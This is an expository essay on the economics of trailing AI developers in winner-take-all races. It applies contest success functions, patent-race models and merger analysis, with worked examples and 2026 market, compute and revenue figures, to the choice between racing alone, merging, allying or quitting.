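# Cooperation and competition among trailing AI developers in winner-take-all races

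## Trailing AI developers and the choice between joining forces and racing alone

A trailing AI developer is an organisation whose general-purpose AI models are less capable than the strongest ones. General-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, can write, program and carry out research tasks. Building one takes skilled staff, a lot of money and a lot of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models. If most of the reward from advanced AI goes to whoever develops it first, a trailing developer has to choose between carrying on alone in the hope of overtaking the leader, joining other trailing developers so that together they match the leader, and reaching an agreement with the leader.

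Economists studied versions of this decision long before modern AI, mostly for patents, lobbying and war. What counts as winning is usually clear in those settings but vague in AI. Some writers mean building AI that can take over AI research, some mean building AI that outperforms people at most work, and others mean gaining a dominant share of the market. A developer too far behind to win by one of these definitions may still have a fair chance by another.

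### Who leads, who trails, and by what measure

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest models on most tests, Google is close to them, and Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developers trail. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on a composite of nine tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, finance and biology. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the proprietary models, and Amazon's Ergo, the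 best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The order was different in users' blind votes on the Arena website from 16 to 22 November, where Google came first, Meta came fourth and no Chinese model made the top 20, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from the Chinese news site IT之家.

Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The method leaves out unreleased models, so if a leader has a stronger model in-house, its true lead is longer.

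The gap in points depends a good deal on which tests go into the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) added or upgraded five of its nine tests in October, and the gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on one of the nine, Terminal-Bench 4.0, but on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions, it got 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Rankings based on tests and rankings based on users' preferences can differ just as sharply. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) found that in early November Meta's Muse Wonder was eighth on the Intelligence Index and third on Arena, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was third on the index and 36th on Arena.

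A developer can also be behind in compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is a serious handicap for Moonshot, a Chinese developer, but it doesn't explain why Amazon or Meta, both American, trails. Among the leaders, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Its future purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). OpenAI has compute commitments of $750 billion (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

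Revenue pays for some of this, and the revenue ranking has already changed once. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion at the end. By the end of July 2026 it had reportedly reached $65 billion and passed OpenAI's, which was a little over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Part of the gap exists because the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and OpenAI records only its own share. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI at $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure for the end of October was $81 billion, so it is ahead either way, but by much less when both companies use the same method.

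Talent is the hardest of these to measure. Headcount is a poor guide because a large training run may depend on a few dozen people who have done one before, and they can change employers.

A developer's best choice of partner depends on what it lacks. A company with plenty of chips and mediocre models might gain a lot from joining with a strong research team that is short of chips. Two developers that are both short of chips can pool the ones they have, but neither has a surplus to offer the other.

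### Prize structures

A prize structure is the rule for how much the first, second and later finishers receive. Here are three ways to divide a prize worth 100 among three developers. In the last row, the developers have put in 50, 30 and 20 units of effort.

| Prize structure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded prizes | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Shares in proportion to effort | 50 | 30 | 20 |

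In a winner-take-all race, a close second earns no more than a distant third, so a developer in second place has little to lose from a gamble such as a risky line of research or a partnership. With graded prizes, it has more to lose. If the second and third developers merge and still finish behind the leader, they collect 30 together instead of the 40 they would have collected separately. With proportional shares, the finishing order doesn't matter in itself, and each extra unit of effort earns a little more.

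People who expect a winner-take-all prize in AI often do so because they expect AI to speed up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at intellectual work could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. If so, the developer with the best model would also have the best help with its research, and its lead would grow. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, above the previous record of 169 and above the trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI's help with AI research is accelerating progress, but add that the score is only one data point.

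The argument from economies of scale does not depend on such feedback. Training a model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. It can charge less or spend the difference on a larger training run. On this view, the market tends towards one or two suppliers even if the technology advances at a steady pace.

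Others have military power in mind. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. The winner could just as easily be a government as a company, and the losers might have no market left to compete in. Much depends on how long a lead would have to last. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, one of the easier military skills to test. That gap is short by the standards of weapons programmes, but it would matter more if AI research were speeding up.

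How closely the actual AI market resembles any row of the table is an empirical question. The fact that several developers sell competing models does not settle it, because all three arguments are about a future prize, which could be much more concentrated than today's revenue.

### The options of a trailing developer

- Race alone. The developer keeps full control, and keeps the whole prize if it wins. It also carries the whole cost if it loses.
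- Merge with another trailing developer. Two developers become one, with a single budget and a single decision-maker, which means that at least one management team gives up control.
- Share compute or research in an alliance. Each partner still decides for itself. The usual trouble is free-riding: a partner contributes less because the others' contributions serve it too.
- Publish open weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon with Ergo. The developer loses sales to anyone who runs the model on their own machines, but outsiders may improve it, and a free alternative limits what the leader can charge.
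- Specialise in one kind of work, or in low prices. Meta's small model Muse Ember matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Intelligence Index at a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis.
- Make terms with the leader. This can be ordinary commerce, as when a cloud company resells the leader's models and keeps a cut. It can also be a bargain over the race itself, for example slower development in return for a share of the proceeds.
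- Quit. The developer stops training its own large models and builds products on other people's, or sells its chips and lets its researchers go.

A developer can combine most of these options, as Moonshot does by publishing its weights while still racing. But the options differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. It can leave an alliance or drop a specialism, but a merger is hard to undo, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

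### Contests and the contest success function

To compare these options, economists often treat the situation as a contest: a competition in which players spend resources that they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. A race, in the technical sense, adds time, so that players can see who is ahead and react. The contest is the simpler of the two and needs only one formula, the contest success function, which turns the players' resources into their chances of winning:

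p_i = x_i^m / (sum of all x_j^m)

Here x_i is what player i spends, p_i is its chance of winning, and the sum runs over all players. The economist Gordon Tullock used this form in 1980 to study lobbying, where firms spend money to win a favour that only one of them can get. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a small advantage in spending raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, everyone has the same chance regardless of spending. When m is very large, the biggest spender is almost certain to win.

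Suppose three developers spend $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion on a winner-take-all prize worth $200 billion. With m = 1, their chances of winning are 50%, 30% and 20%. With m = 2, we square the budgets before calculating each developer's share of the total, so the first developer's chance is 2,500/3,800, or about 66%, and the others' are about 24% and 11%. A developer's expected profit is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spent. For the third developer, that is $20 billion when m = 1 but only about $1 billion when m = 2, so in the second case it would do almost as well by quitting.

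"Winner-take-all" describes what the winner gets, while decisiveness, measured by the exponent m, describes how reliably the biggest spender wins. A lottery with a single jackpot is winner-take-all but not at all decisive in this sense, since someone with half the tickets still loses half the time. When m = 1, a winner-take-all contest pays each player the same on average as if the prize were divided in proportion to spending, but it carries more risk, which matters to a company that could go bankrupt if it loses.

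In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The budgets above are not an equilibrium, because with m = 1 the second developer could raise its expected profit from $30 billion to about $30.4 billion by spending $31 billion.

Some of this model fits AI poorly. The formula needs a single number for each player's resources, but developers differ in chips, staff and know-how. The assumption that losers recover nothing is also too strong, since a developer that comes second can still use its data centres to serve customers, or rent them out. There is also no agreed value of m for AI, so modellers have to choose one, and their choice can reverse the conclusion about whether two trailing developers should pool their resources.

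### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use mathematical models to find out which assumptions an answer depends on, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI. In laboratory experiments, people play simplified contests for real money, so researchers can see where behaviour departs from the equilibrium, for instance when players spend too much or refuse a profitable alliance. The subjects are often students playing for small sums, and a company's board may behave differently.

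Earlier technology contests involved real companies and governments with real stakes, but there are few good cases, and people tend to remember the alliances that ended in famous success or failure. Measurements of today's AI market are directly relevant to the prize structure and the cost of catching up, but they go out of date within months, as the rankings above probably will. The alliances that AI developers formed in 2025 and 2026 are the closest evidence to the question, but for most of them it is too early to know whether the partners did better than they would have alone.

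## What race models predict for a competitor that is behind

The contest formula treats spending as a single decision, made before anyone is ahead. A trailing developer already knows that it is behind, and it can change its spending as the gap grows or shrinks. In the 1980s, economists modeled this situation in patent races, usually with two firms and one patent. In most of these models, the trailing firm does less research than the leader, and sometimes it gives up. Some of the exceptions resemble AI development more closely than the basic model does.

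### Preemption and leapfrogging

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when a small head start is enough to end a race. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research. Both firms work at the same fixed speed, so the later starter always has less experience, though it could still win by luck. The race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end.

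Suppose the prize is worth 100 and seeing the race through costs 60. A firm racing alone makes a profit of 40. Two evenly matched firms each have a 50% chance of the prize, so each expects to lose 10, and one of them should leave. As a firm gains experience, it has less left to spend before the discovery, so eventually it expects to profit from continuing even against a rival. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and won't leave after that, so the other firm has to. Both firms can foresee this at the start, so the follower quits immediately, even if it is only a day behind. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

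The argument fails if the prize is large enough for both firms to expect a profit from staying in the race. With a prize of 200 and the same costs, each firm expects to make 40, so neither has a reason to leave. If the prize from advanced AI is many times the cost of pursuing it, then a small gap should not drive trailing developers out.

It also fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, overtaking it in one jump instead of closing the gap step by step. In the second model, a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable one. A follower that gets lucky may finish this first stage before the leader, and its chance of winning may then rise enough to make the former leader quit. But a follower with no real prospect of becoming the favourite drops out, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

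The third model replaces luck with delayed observation. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or sprint by taking two, which costs more than twice as much as one. Neither firm sees the other's choice until the period is over. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30, and the leader has one step left while the follower has two. The follower would sprint if the leader were sure to take a single step, because it would then tie and have a 50% chance of the prize. But if the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have sprinted unnecessarily.

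In equilibrium, both firms randomize. With these numbers, the leader takes the cheap step 60% of the time and the follower sprints 40% of the time. The follower therefore ties in 24% of races and wins 12%. Its expected profit is zero because its average winnings and average cost are both 12.

In this model, a follower two or more steps behind always quits, however big the prize. A bigger prize does widen the range of positions from which a follower one step behind keeps competing. If the firms can observe each other twice as often, the largest gap at which a follower keeps competing shrinks by half. If they can observe each other without delay, the result is ε-preemption again.

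### The discouragement effect

Distance from the finish is only one reason a follower gives up. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes a model he built with Christopher Harris, in which two firms take turns deciding how far to advance and luck plays no part. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other stops, and the leader continues at the pace it would have chosen with no rival. The lead required also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how efficiently it does research and how heavily it discounts future money, so a firm that is further from the finish can make the nearer one quit. A trailing AI developer with cheap capital or unusually efficient research may therefore be in a better position than its benchmark scores suggest.

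Adding luck makes the outcome less extreme. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader still puts in more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a race with two stages. Economists call the follower's tendency to cut its effort the discouragement effect.

Vickers worked out a small example in which the first firm to complete three stages wins. Each firm chooses an effort rate x, which is also its chance per unit of time of completing its current stage. Effort costs x²/2 per unit of time, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The table lists the equilibrium efforts for a prize worth 1 and the follower's resulting chance of winning.

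| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 23% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 6% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 20% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |

When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the follower's expected profit after research costs is about 8% of the prize, and the leader's is 62%. If the follower draws level, its expected profit rises to 33%. The leader also slows down when its lead is large. With one stage left against the follower's three, it works at about a quarter of the rate it would choose in a tie. *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players* (Barbieri and Serena, 2022) describes both effects, with the laggard giving up and the front-runner easing up.

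A leader that eases up can give the follower a chance to catch up. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm's chance of success depends on its accumulated knowledge as well as its current spending. A leader with a large stock of knowledge can spend less, and the follower may then outspend it. The follower always does so if extra knowledge brings diminishing returns, but if it brings increasing returns, the follower spends to catch up only once its own stock is large enough.

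If AI speeds up AI research, then research has increasing returns, which is the worse case for a developer that is far behind. Evidence from outside AI is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory experiment, found only limited support for the Harris and Vickers model, and *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites several studies in which firms that were behind did more to catch up.

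### Incumbents and challengers

The leader in these models is ahead in research but may not have any customers yet. Other models start with an incumbent that already controls the market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will usually outspend a challenger to keep it out of the market. Suppose the incumbent would earn 100 if it patented a new technology. If the challenger patented it instead, the two would compete, and the incumbent would earn 20 and the challenger 40. The patent is worth 80 to the incumbent but only 40 to the challenger. In their model the firm that spends the most is certain to get the patent, so the incumbent spends slightly more than 40 and the challenger doesn't try to get it.

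A year later, Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* reached the opposite conclusion. In her model, spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery but doesn't guarantee it, and the incumbent invests less than the challenger. The clearest case is a drastic innovation, one so much better than the old technology that whoever gets it has the market to itself. The new monopoly is worth the same to both firms, but for the incumbent it would replace existing profits. If the incumbent slows its research a little, it is less likely to win but on average keeps those profits for longer. The challenger has no current profits to prolong, so it invests more and wins more than half the time. Vickers adds that with several identical challengers, the incumbent is less likely to win than any one of them.

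The two results differ because Gilbert and Newbery assume that the biggest spender is certain to win, while Reinganum does not. In the contest success function, m is enormous for Gilbert and Newbery and 1 for Reinganum, with research rates in place of budgets. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves mattered more. They built an example with no uncertainty in which both firms move at the same time and the challenger is still more likely to win. Vickers concluded that both assumptions matter. The size of the innovation also matters. Gilbert points out that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent can invest more than twice as much as the challenger even when discovery is uncertain.

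AI research is uncertain, which favours Reinganum's version, but whether the next innovation is drastic depends on what counts as winning. An AI system that could take over AI research might be drastic, but a model that scores a few points higher is not. Existing profits may also give an AI leader little reason to delay a successor, because those profits don't last. Moonshot took about two months to match Claude Fable 5.1's score, so Anthropic could not have protected its position for long by holding back a successor. In Reinganum's model, when a rival is very likely to succeed, the incumbent has almost as much reason to invest as the challenger.

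Preemption gets expensive when there are several ways into the market because, as Vickers notes, the incumbent has to win every relevant patent, while a challenger needs only one. With three equally good routes and the numbers above, the incumbent would have to spend 120 to protect something worth 80. A trailing AI developer is harder to shut out if it can choose among several research directions than if it has to follow the leader's.

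The challenger may not need to sell a product. Salant's 1982 *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* showed that if firms can sell patents after the race, the more efficient researcher always wins. A challenger that would make only 40 by competing could sell its patent to the incumbent for up to 80. Gilbert and Newbery answered that the incumbent could also buy the challenger's research team or equipment before the race.

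Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, restored the incumbent's advantage under different assumptions. If anyone is free to enter and the incumbent can commit to its research spending before others decide, it has more incentive to invest than any outsider. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments might work this way, although it also needs much of the capacity they cover to serve customers.

### What a second prize changes

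All these models have one prize. In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) asked how an organiser should divide a fixed sum among the places to draw the most total effort from contestants who differ in ability and know only their own. The organiser should put everything into the first prize unless each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, in which case several prizes may be better.

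AI research probably resembles the second case over short periods, since a developer that wants to double its research within a year has to compete for scarce chips and staff. But nobody sets the prizes in AI to maximise total effort, and the total doesn't show how much effort any one competitor makes. The contestants in Moldovanu and Sela's model also don't know who is ahead, so they can't be discouraged by seeing that they are behind.

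The effect of a second prize on a particular laggard depends heavily on how many others are in the race. With two competitors, the second prize goes to the loser. If Vickers's three-stage race paid 70 to the winner and 30 to the loser, the firms would be competing only for the difference of 40. Both would cut their efforts by 60% compared with a race that paid 100 to the winner alone, and their chances of winning would stay the same. A follower with two stages left, against a leader with one, would expect to make about 33 instead of 8, including the 30 that even the loser receives.

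With three or more competitors, a laggard has to beat somebody to get the second prize. Suppose extra spending would raise a laggard's chance of coming first from 5% to 6%, and its chance of coming second from 45% to 55%. In a winner-take-all race with a prize of 100, that spending raises its expected winnings by 1. With prizes of 60, 30 and 10, it raises them by 2.5. Now suppose a leader could raise its chance of coming first from 90% to 95%, and would come second if it lost. Its expected winnings rise by 5 in the winner-take-all race but only 1.5 with the graded prizes. In this example, the graded prizes increase the laggard's incentive to spend and reduce the leader's.

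### Why laggards take risks

A competitor that is behind can also change the kind of research it does. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) models a two-stage race and finds that a follower is more likely than a leader to choose a riskier research path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

Suppose two developers each finish a model, and the one with the better result takes the whole prize. The leader's result has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and the laggard's has a mean of 90. The results are independent and normally distributed. If the laggard's standard deviation is also 5, the difference between the results has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), or about 7.1. The laggard has to make up 10 points, which is 1.41 standard deviations, and it succeeds about 8% of the time. If it switches to a method with a standard deviation of 20, the difference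 has a standard deviation of √(25 + 400), or about 20.6. Ten points is now 0.49 standard deviations, and the laggard wins about 31% of the time.

The gamble doesn't raise the laggard's average result, and it makes a very bad result more likely, but with a single prize, losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. The gamble would be worth taking even if it lowered the laggard's average, as long as the average stayed above about 71. The leader, by contrast, does better with methods it knows, because the laggard's chance of winning would rise to 36% if the leader also took up a method with a standard deviation of 20.

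The laggard's gamble has to differ from what the leader is doing, because developers that use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 and each has a standard deviation of 5, the laggard's chance of overtaking falls from 8% to about 2%. Copying the leader's methods may be the easiest way for the laggard to raise its average result, but it is a poor way to overtake. Vickers found that fewer firms stay in the race as the correlation between their technological uncertainties increases.

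Prizes for second and third place remove most of the reason to gamble. If a third developer with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 joins the winner-take-all race, the risky method raises the second developer's expected prize from about 8 to 31. With prizes of 60, 30 and 10, the risky method raises it only from about 31 to 33, because the chance of coming last increases as much as the chance of coming first. A board worried about bankruptcy might well reject the risky method in that case.

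In practice, riskier research doesn't always improve the chance of an outstanding result. An untested model design might produce one, but rushing a training run mostly adds ways to fail, and a trailing developer gains nothing from that.

### Finish lines, patents and hidden progress

Unlike a patent race, AI development may have no fixed finish line, and AI developers earn money along the way. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is mainly about a shared risk of disaster, but its model is closer to these conditions. In it, two AI firms earn profits continuously, and no discovery ends the race. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. An improvement of a given size in the model raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however far behind the firm is.

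In both main equilibria of one race model, the trailing firm keeps developing at full speed. This is the opposite of the discouragement effect, but it depends on development having no direct cost, which is a strong assumption given Anthropic's spending on compute. Even in a race with no finish line, a trailing developer might quit because each improvement earns less than it costs.

A patent also shuts out everyone who comes second, but a developer cannot patent a level of capability, so others can train an equally capable model by their own methods. Gilbert describes a case in which this does not help a laggard. If two firms with the same technology would cut prices until neither made a profit, the second to develop it could never recover its research costs. No sensible firm would try, and the first would have the market to itself without any patent.

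How close AI comes to that case depends on whether customers treat models of similar capability as interchangeable. They don't seem to treat them as fully interchangeable, since users' preferences on Arena differ so much from the test rankings. A trailing developer may therefore be able to match the leader on tests and still sell a product that differs from the leader's.

The race models also assume that firms can see each other's progress, at least after a delay. AI developers can see the systems their rivals release but not the ones their rivals are still using internally. Fudenberg and Koh include a lag between building a capability and deploying it, and a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the 1983 model, by contrast, the delay in seeing progress helped the follower, which could catch up before the leader noticed.

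Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, modelled races in which each firm's progress is secret and changes at random, and found that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure. A trailing AI developer that can't see its rivals' progress could keep spending money on a race it has already lost, or quit because of a lead that was about to disappear.

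## When a merger of weaker competitors pays

In the race models above, each laggard competes alone, but two laggards can also merge and face the leader as one developer. A merger avoids the free-riding that arises when partners keep making separate decisions. Whether it helps depends mainly on how decisive the contest is and whether the developers can change their spending afterwards. It also depends on what the owners want, because some mergers raise profits but make it less likely that anyone overtakes the leader.

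### Fixed resources

Suppose a leader has 5 units of resources, two laggards have 3 units each, and all three use everything they have to compete for a single prize. If the laggards merge, they compete with 6 units and split the prize equally when they win. The table shows the results of the contest success function with and without the merger.

| Decisiveness (m) | Each laggard's chance alone | Half the merged developer's chance | Leader's chance before and after the merger |
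|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 26% | 39%, then 48% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 45%, then 45% |
| 2 | 21% | 30% | 58%, then 41% |
| 5 | 7% | 36% | 87%, then 29% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 49% | almost 100%, then 3% |

At m = 1, the merger changes nothing, because the laggards hold 6 of the 11 units with or without it. At m = 20, the laggards have almost no chance of winning separately, but together they win 97% of the time because their 6 units exceed the leader's 5.

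In the formula, a player with x units has a weight of x^m. Two separate laggards with x and y units have a combined weight of x^m + y^m. A merger changes this to (x + y)^m and leaves the leader's weight the same. The merger therefore raises the laggards' joint chance exactly when (x + y)^m is greater than x^m + y^m, which is true only when m is above 1. At m = 2, for example, merging two laggards with 3 units each raises their combined weight from 9 + 9 = 18 to 36.

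In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) proved the same result for alliances. Two of three players will ally against the third if and only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that combined resources carry more weight than the same resources used separately. In this model, allies who win must then fight each other for the prize. Equally strong partners each win that second fight half the time, so the arithmetic is the same as for a merger. In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of such models, Bloch (2010) notes that the partners gain nothing at m = 1, which Kai Konrad has called the paradox of alliance formation.

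The condition doesn't depend on the leader's size, so laggards can gain from merging and still have very little chance of winning. At m = 2, for example, two laggards with 3 units each would gain from merging even against a leader with 20 units, but each one's share would rise only from 2% to 4%.

Skaperdas also found that the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. In the example at m = 2, a laggard that joined the leader would be on the winning side 88% of the time but would then usually lose the fight over the prize. Its overall chance would be 23%, compared with 30% if it joined the other laggard. Joining the leader becomes slightly better for the laggard if the leader can commit in advance to giving it 35% of the prize after a win. The laggard would then expect about 31% of the prize, and the leader would expect 57%, compared with 41% if the laggards combine.

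Partners of unequal size may gain very different amounts. Bloch describes an example by Tan and Wang in which three players have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 units and m is 2. If each competes alone, their chances of winning are 55%, 38% and 6%. If the two weaker players ally and, after beating the strongest, fight each other for the prize, the chances become 42%, 50% and 8%. The middle player becomes the favourite, while the smallest gains only about two percentage points. With four players, Tan and Wang found that the three weaker ones ally against the strongest if it has more units than the two weakest combined. Otherwise the four form two pairs.

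The condition on f also works for other formulas. In one that Bloch discusses, a player with resources x has a weight of e^(kx), where k plays a role similar to m, and the odds between two players depend on the difference between their resources instead of the ratio. A player with no resources has a weight of 1, so it still has some chance of winning. Two tiny laggards therefore have a combined weight of about 2 separately but only about 1 after merging. Equal laggards gain from merging only if kx is greater than about 0.69 for each of them, so they can be too small to benefit. If two laggards with 3 units each merge against a leader with 5, their joint chance of winning falls from 57% to 55% when k is 0.2, but rises from 42% to 62% when k is 0.5.

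### When developers choose how much to spend

In practice, a merged company reconsiders its budget, and so do its rivals. In *Merger in Contests*, Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000) studied mergers between firms that choose their own effort and found that the profit from merging depends on the number of contestants, how decisive the contest is and the form it takes after the merger.

Suppose m = 1 and the prize is worth 1. Let c be a firm's cost per unit of effort, p its chance of winning, and X the total effort of all firms. One more unit of effort raises the firm's chance of winning by (1 − p)/X, and the firm adds effort until that gain equals c, so p = 1 − cX. Its profit is its chance of winning minus its spending, or p − cpX = p². With n active firms, X equals (n − 1) divided by the sum of their unit costs. *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2002)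 derives the equilibrium efforts in the same way.

Three equal firms each win a third of the time and earn 1/9. If two of them merge, two equal firms remain, each with a 1/2 chance of winning and a profit of 1/4. Each partner gets half of that, 1/8, slightly more than 1/9. The gain comes entirely from lower spending, since the partners' joint chance of winning falls from two thirds to one half. The third firm's profit rises from 1/9 to 1/4 without its merging, twice what each partner gets.

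When two of four equal firms merge, their combined profit falls from 2/16, or 0.125, to 1/9, or about 0.111. Two-firm mergers are also unprofitable with any larger number of equal firms, because more of the benefit goes to outsiders. Larger mergers can be profitable if enough firms join. Kräkel and Sliwka show that such a minimum exists whenever there are more than three firms, and by their formula it is eight firms out of ten.

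Getting that many firms to agree is difficult because each would rather stay out. If three of four equal firms merged, they would together earn 1/4. But any firm that refused while the other two went ahead would earn 1/9, so a buyer would have to offer each of the other two at least that much. After paying 2/9, the buyer would be left with about 0.03, less than the 0.06 it would earn without a merger. When Kräkel and Sliwka let all the firms bid for one another at the same time, no merger took place if there were five or more firms, but four firms could still merge into two pairs or a monopoly.

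These results assume that managers maximise profit. Kräkel and Sliwka also let owners reward managers partly for sales, which makes managers spend more aggressively and lowers everyone's profit. Four equal firms then earn 0.025 each instead of 0.0625, and a merger of two raises their combined profit from 0.05 to 0.067. With these sales incentives, every merger pays when there are five firms or fewer. AI developers that put revenue growth ahead of profit may be closer to this case.

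Greater decisiveness has a similar effect. When n equal firms all compete, each earns an equilibrium profit of (n − m(n − 1))/n², provided this is not negative. At m = 1.2, two of four firms together earn 0.05 before merging and 0.067 afterwards, so the merger that lost money at m = 1 is now profitable. However, at m = 1.2 there is also an equilibrium in which only three of the four firms compete. Cornes and Hartley (2001) found that increasing returns typically lead to several equilibria in winner-take-all contests between unequal players. The predicted effect of a merger then depends on which equilibrium the firms start in and which one they move to.

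### A leader with lower costs

The firms in these examples are equal, so none is behind. Suppose instead that m is 1 and the leader's unit cost is half that of each of two laggards, perhaps because it has better research methods or cheaper chips. The leader then wins 60% of the time and each laggard 20%. The next table compares this case with a merger that leaves the laggards' unit cost unchanged and with mergers that reduce it.

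| | Separate | Merged, same unit cost | Merged, 25% lower | Merged, 50% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggards' joint chance | 40% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Profit per laggard | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Leader's profit | 0.360 | 0.444 | 0.360 | 0.250 |

Without any saving, the merger raises each laggard's profit from 0.04 to 0.056, even though their joint chance of winning falls from 40% to 33%. The laggards no longer compete with each other, so they spend 0.22 in total instead of 0.32, and this reduction is worth more to them than the lost chance of the prize. The leader also spends slightly less, wins more often and makes more money.

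The merger raises the laggards' joint chance of winning only if it cuts their unit cost by more than 25%. If the leader's unit cost is 0.5, each laggard's is 1 and the merged firm's is c, the merged firm wins with probability 0.5/(0.5 + c). This is more than the laggards' joint 40% without a merger only if c is below 0.75. More generally, if the leader's unit cost is a fraction r of the laggards', the merger has to cut their unit cost by a fraction greater than r/2. If the leader's unit cost is a fifth of the laggards', their joint chance without a merger is only 18%, and a saving of just over 10% would raise it.

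A merger might save that much if each company has what the other lacks, but otherwise it may save little more than the cost of duplicated work. Boudreau and Sanders find in *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements* that cost savings can also make an alliance profitable for partners who still make their own decisions, although the savings don't fully solve free-riding.

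A merger between two laggards is less attractive when a third stays outside. When one leader has half the costs of three equal laggards, each laggard earns about 0.0204. If two of them merge, their combined profit falls slightly, from 0.0408 to 0.0400, while the outsider's profit nearly doubles. If all three merge, their combined profit rises from 0.061 to 0.111.

If two leaders each have half the laggards' unit cost, the laggards do best to spend nothing, even if they merge, unless the merger lowers their costs. If it cuts their unit cost by 25%, the merged firm has a 14% chance of winning and a profit of 0.02. The two-leader case is probably closer to the position of a trailing AI developer, which faces both Anthropic and OpenAI. In that case, laggards have a reason to merge only if they can do something together more cheaply than either could alone.

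### Budget limits

Spending is often limited because lenders won't lend more or suppliers have no more chips to sell. Konrad and Kovenock (2009) showed in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* that such limits can make an alliance worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. They model a fully decisive contest, in which the biggest spender is certain to win.

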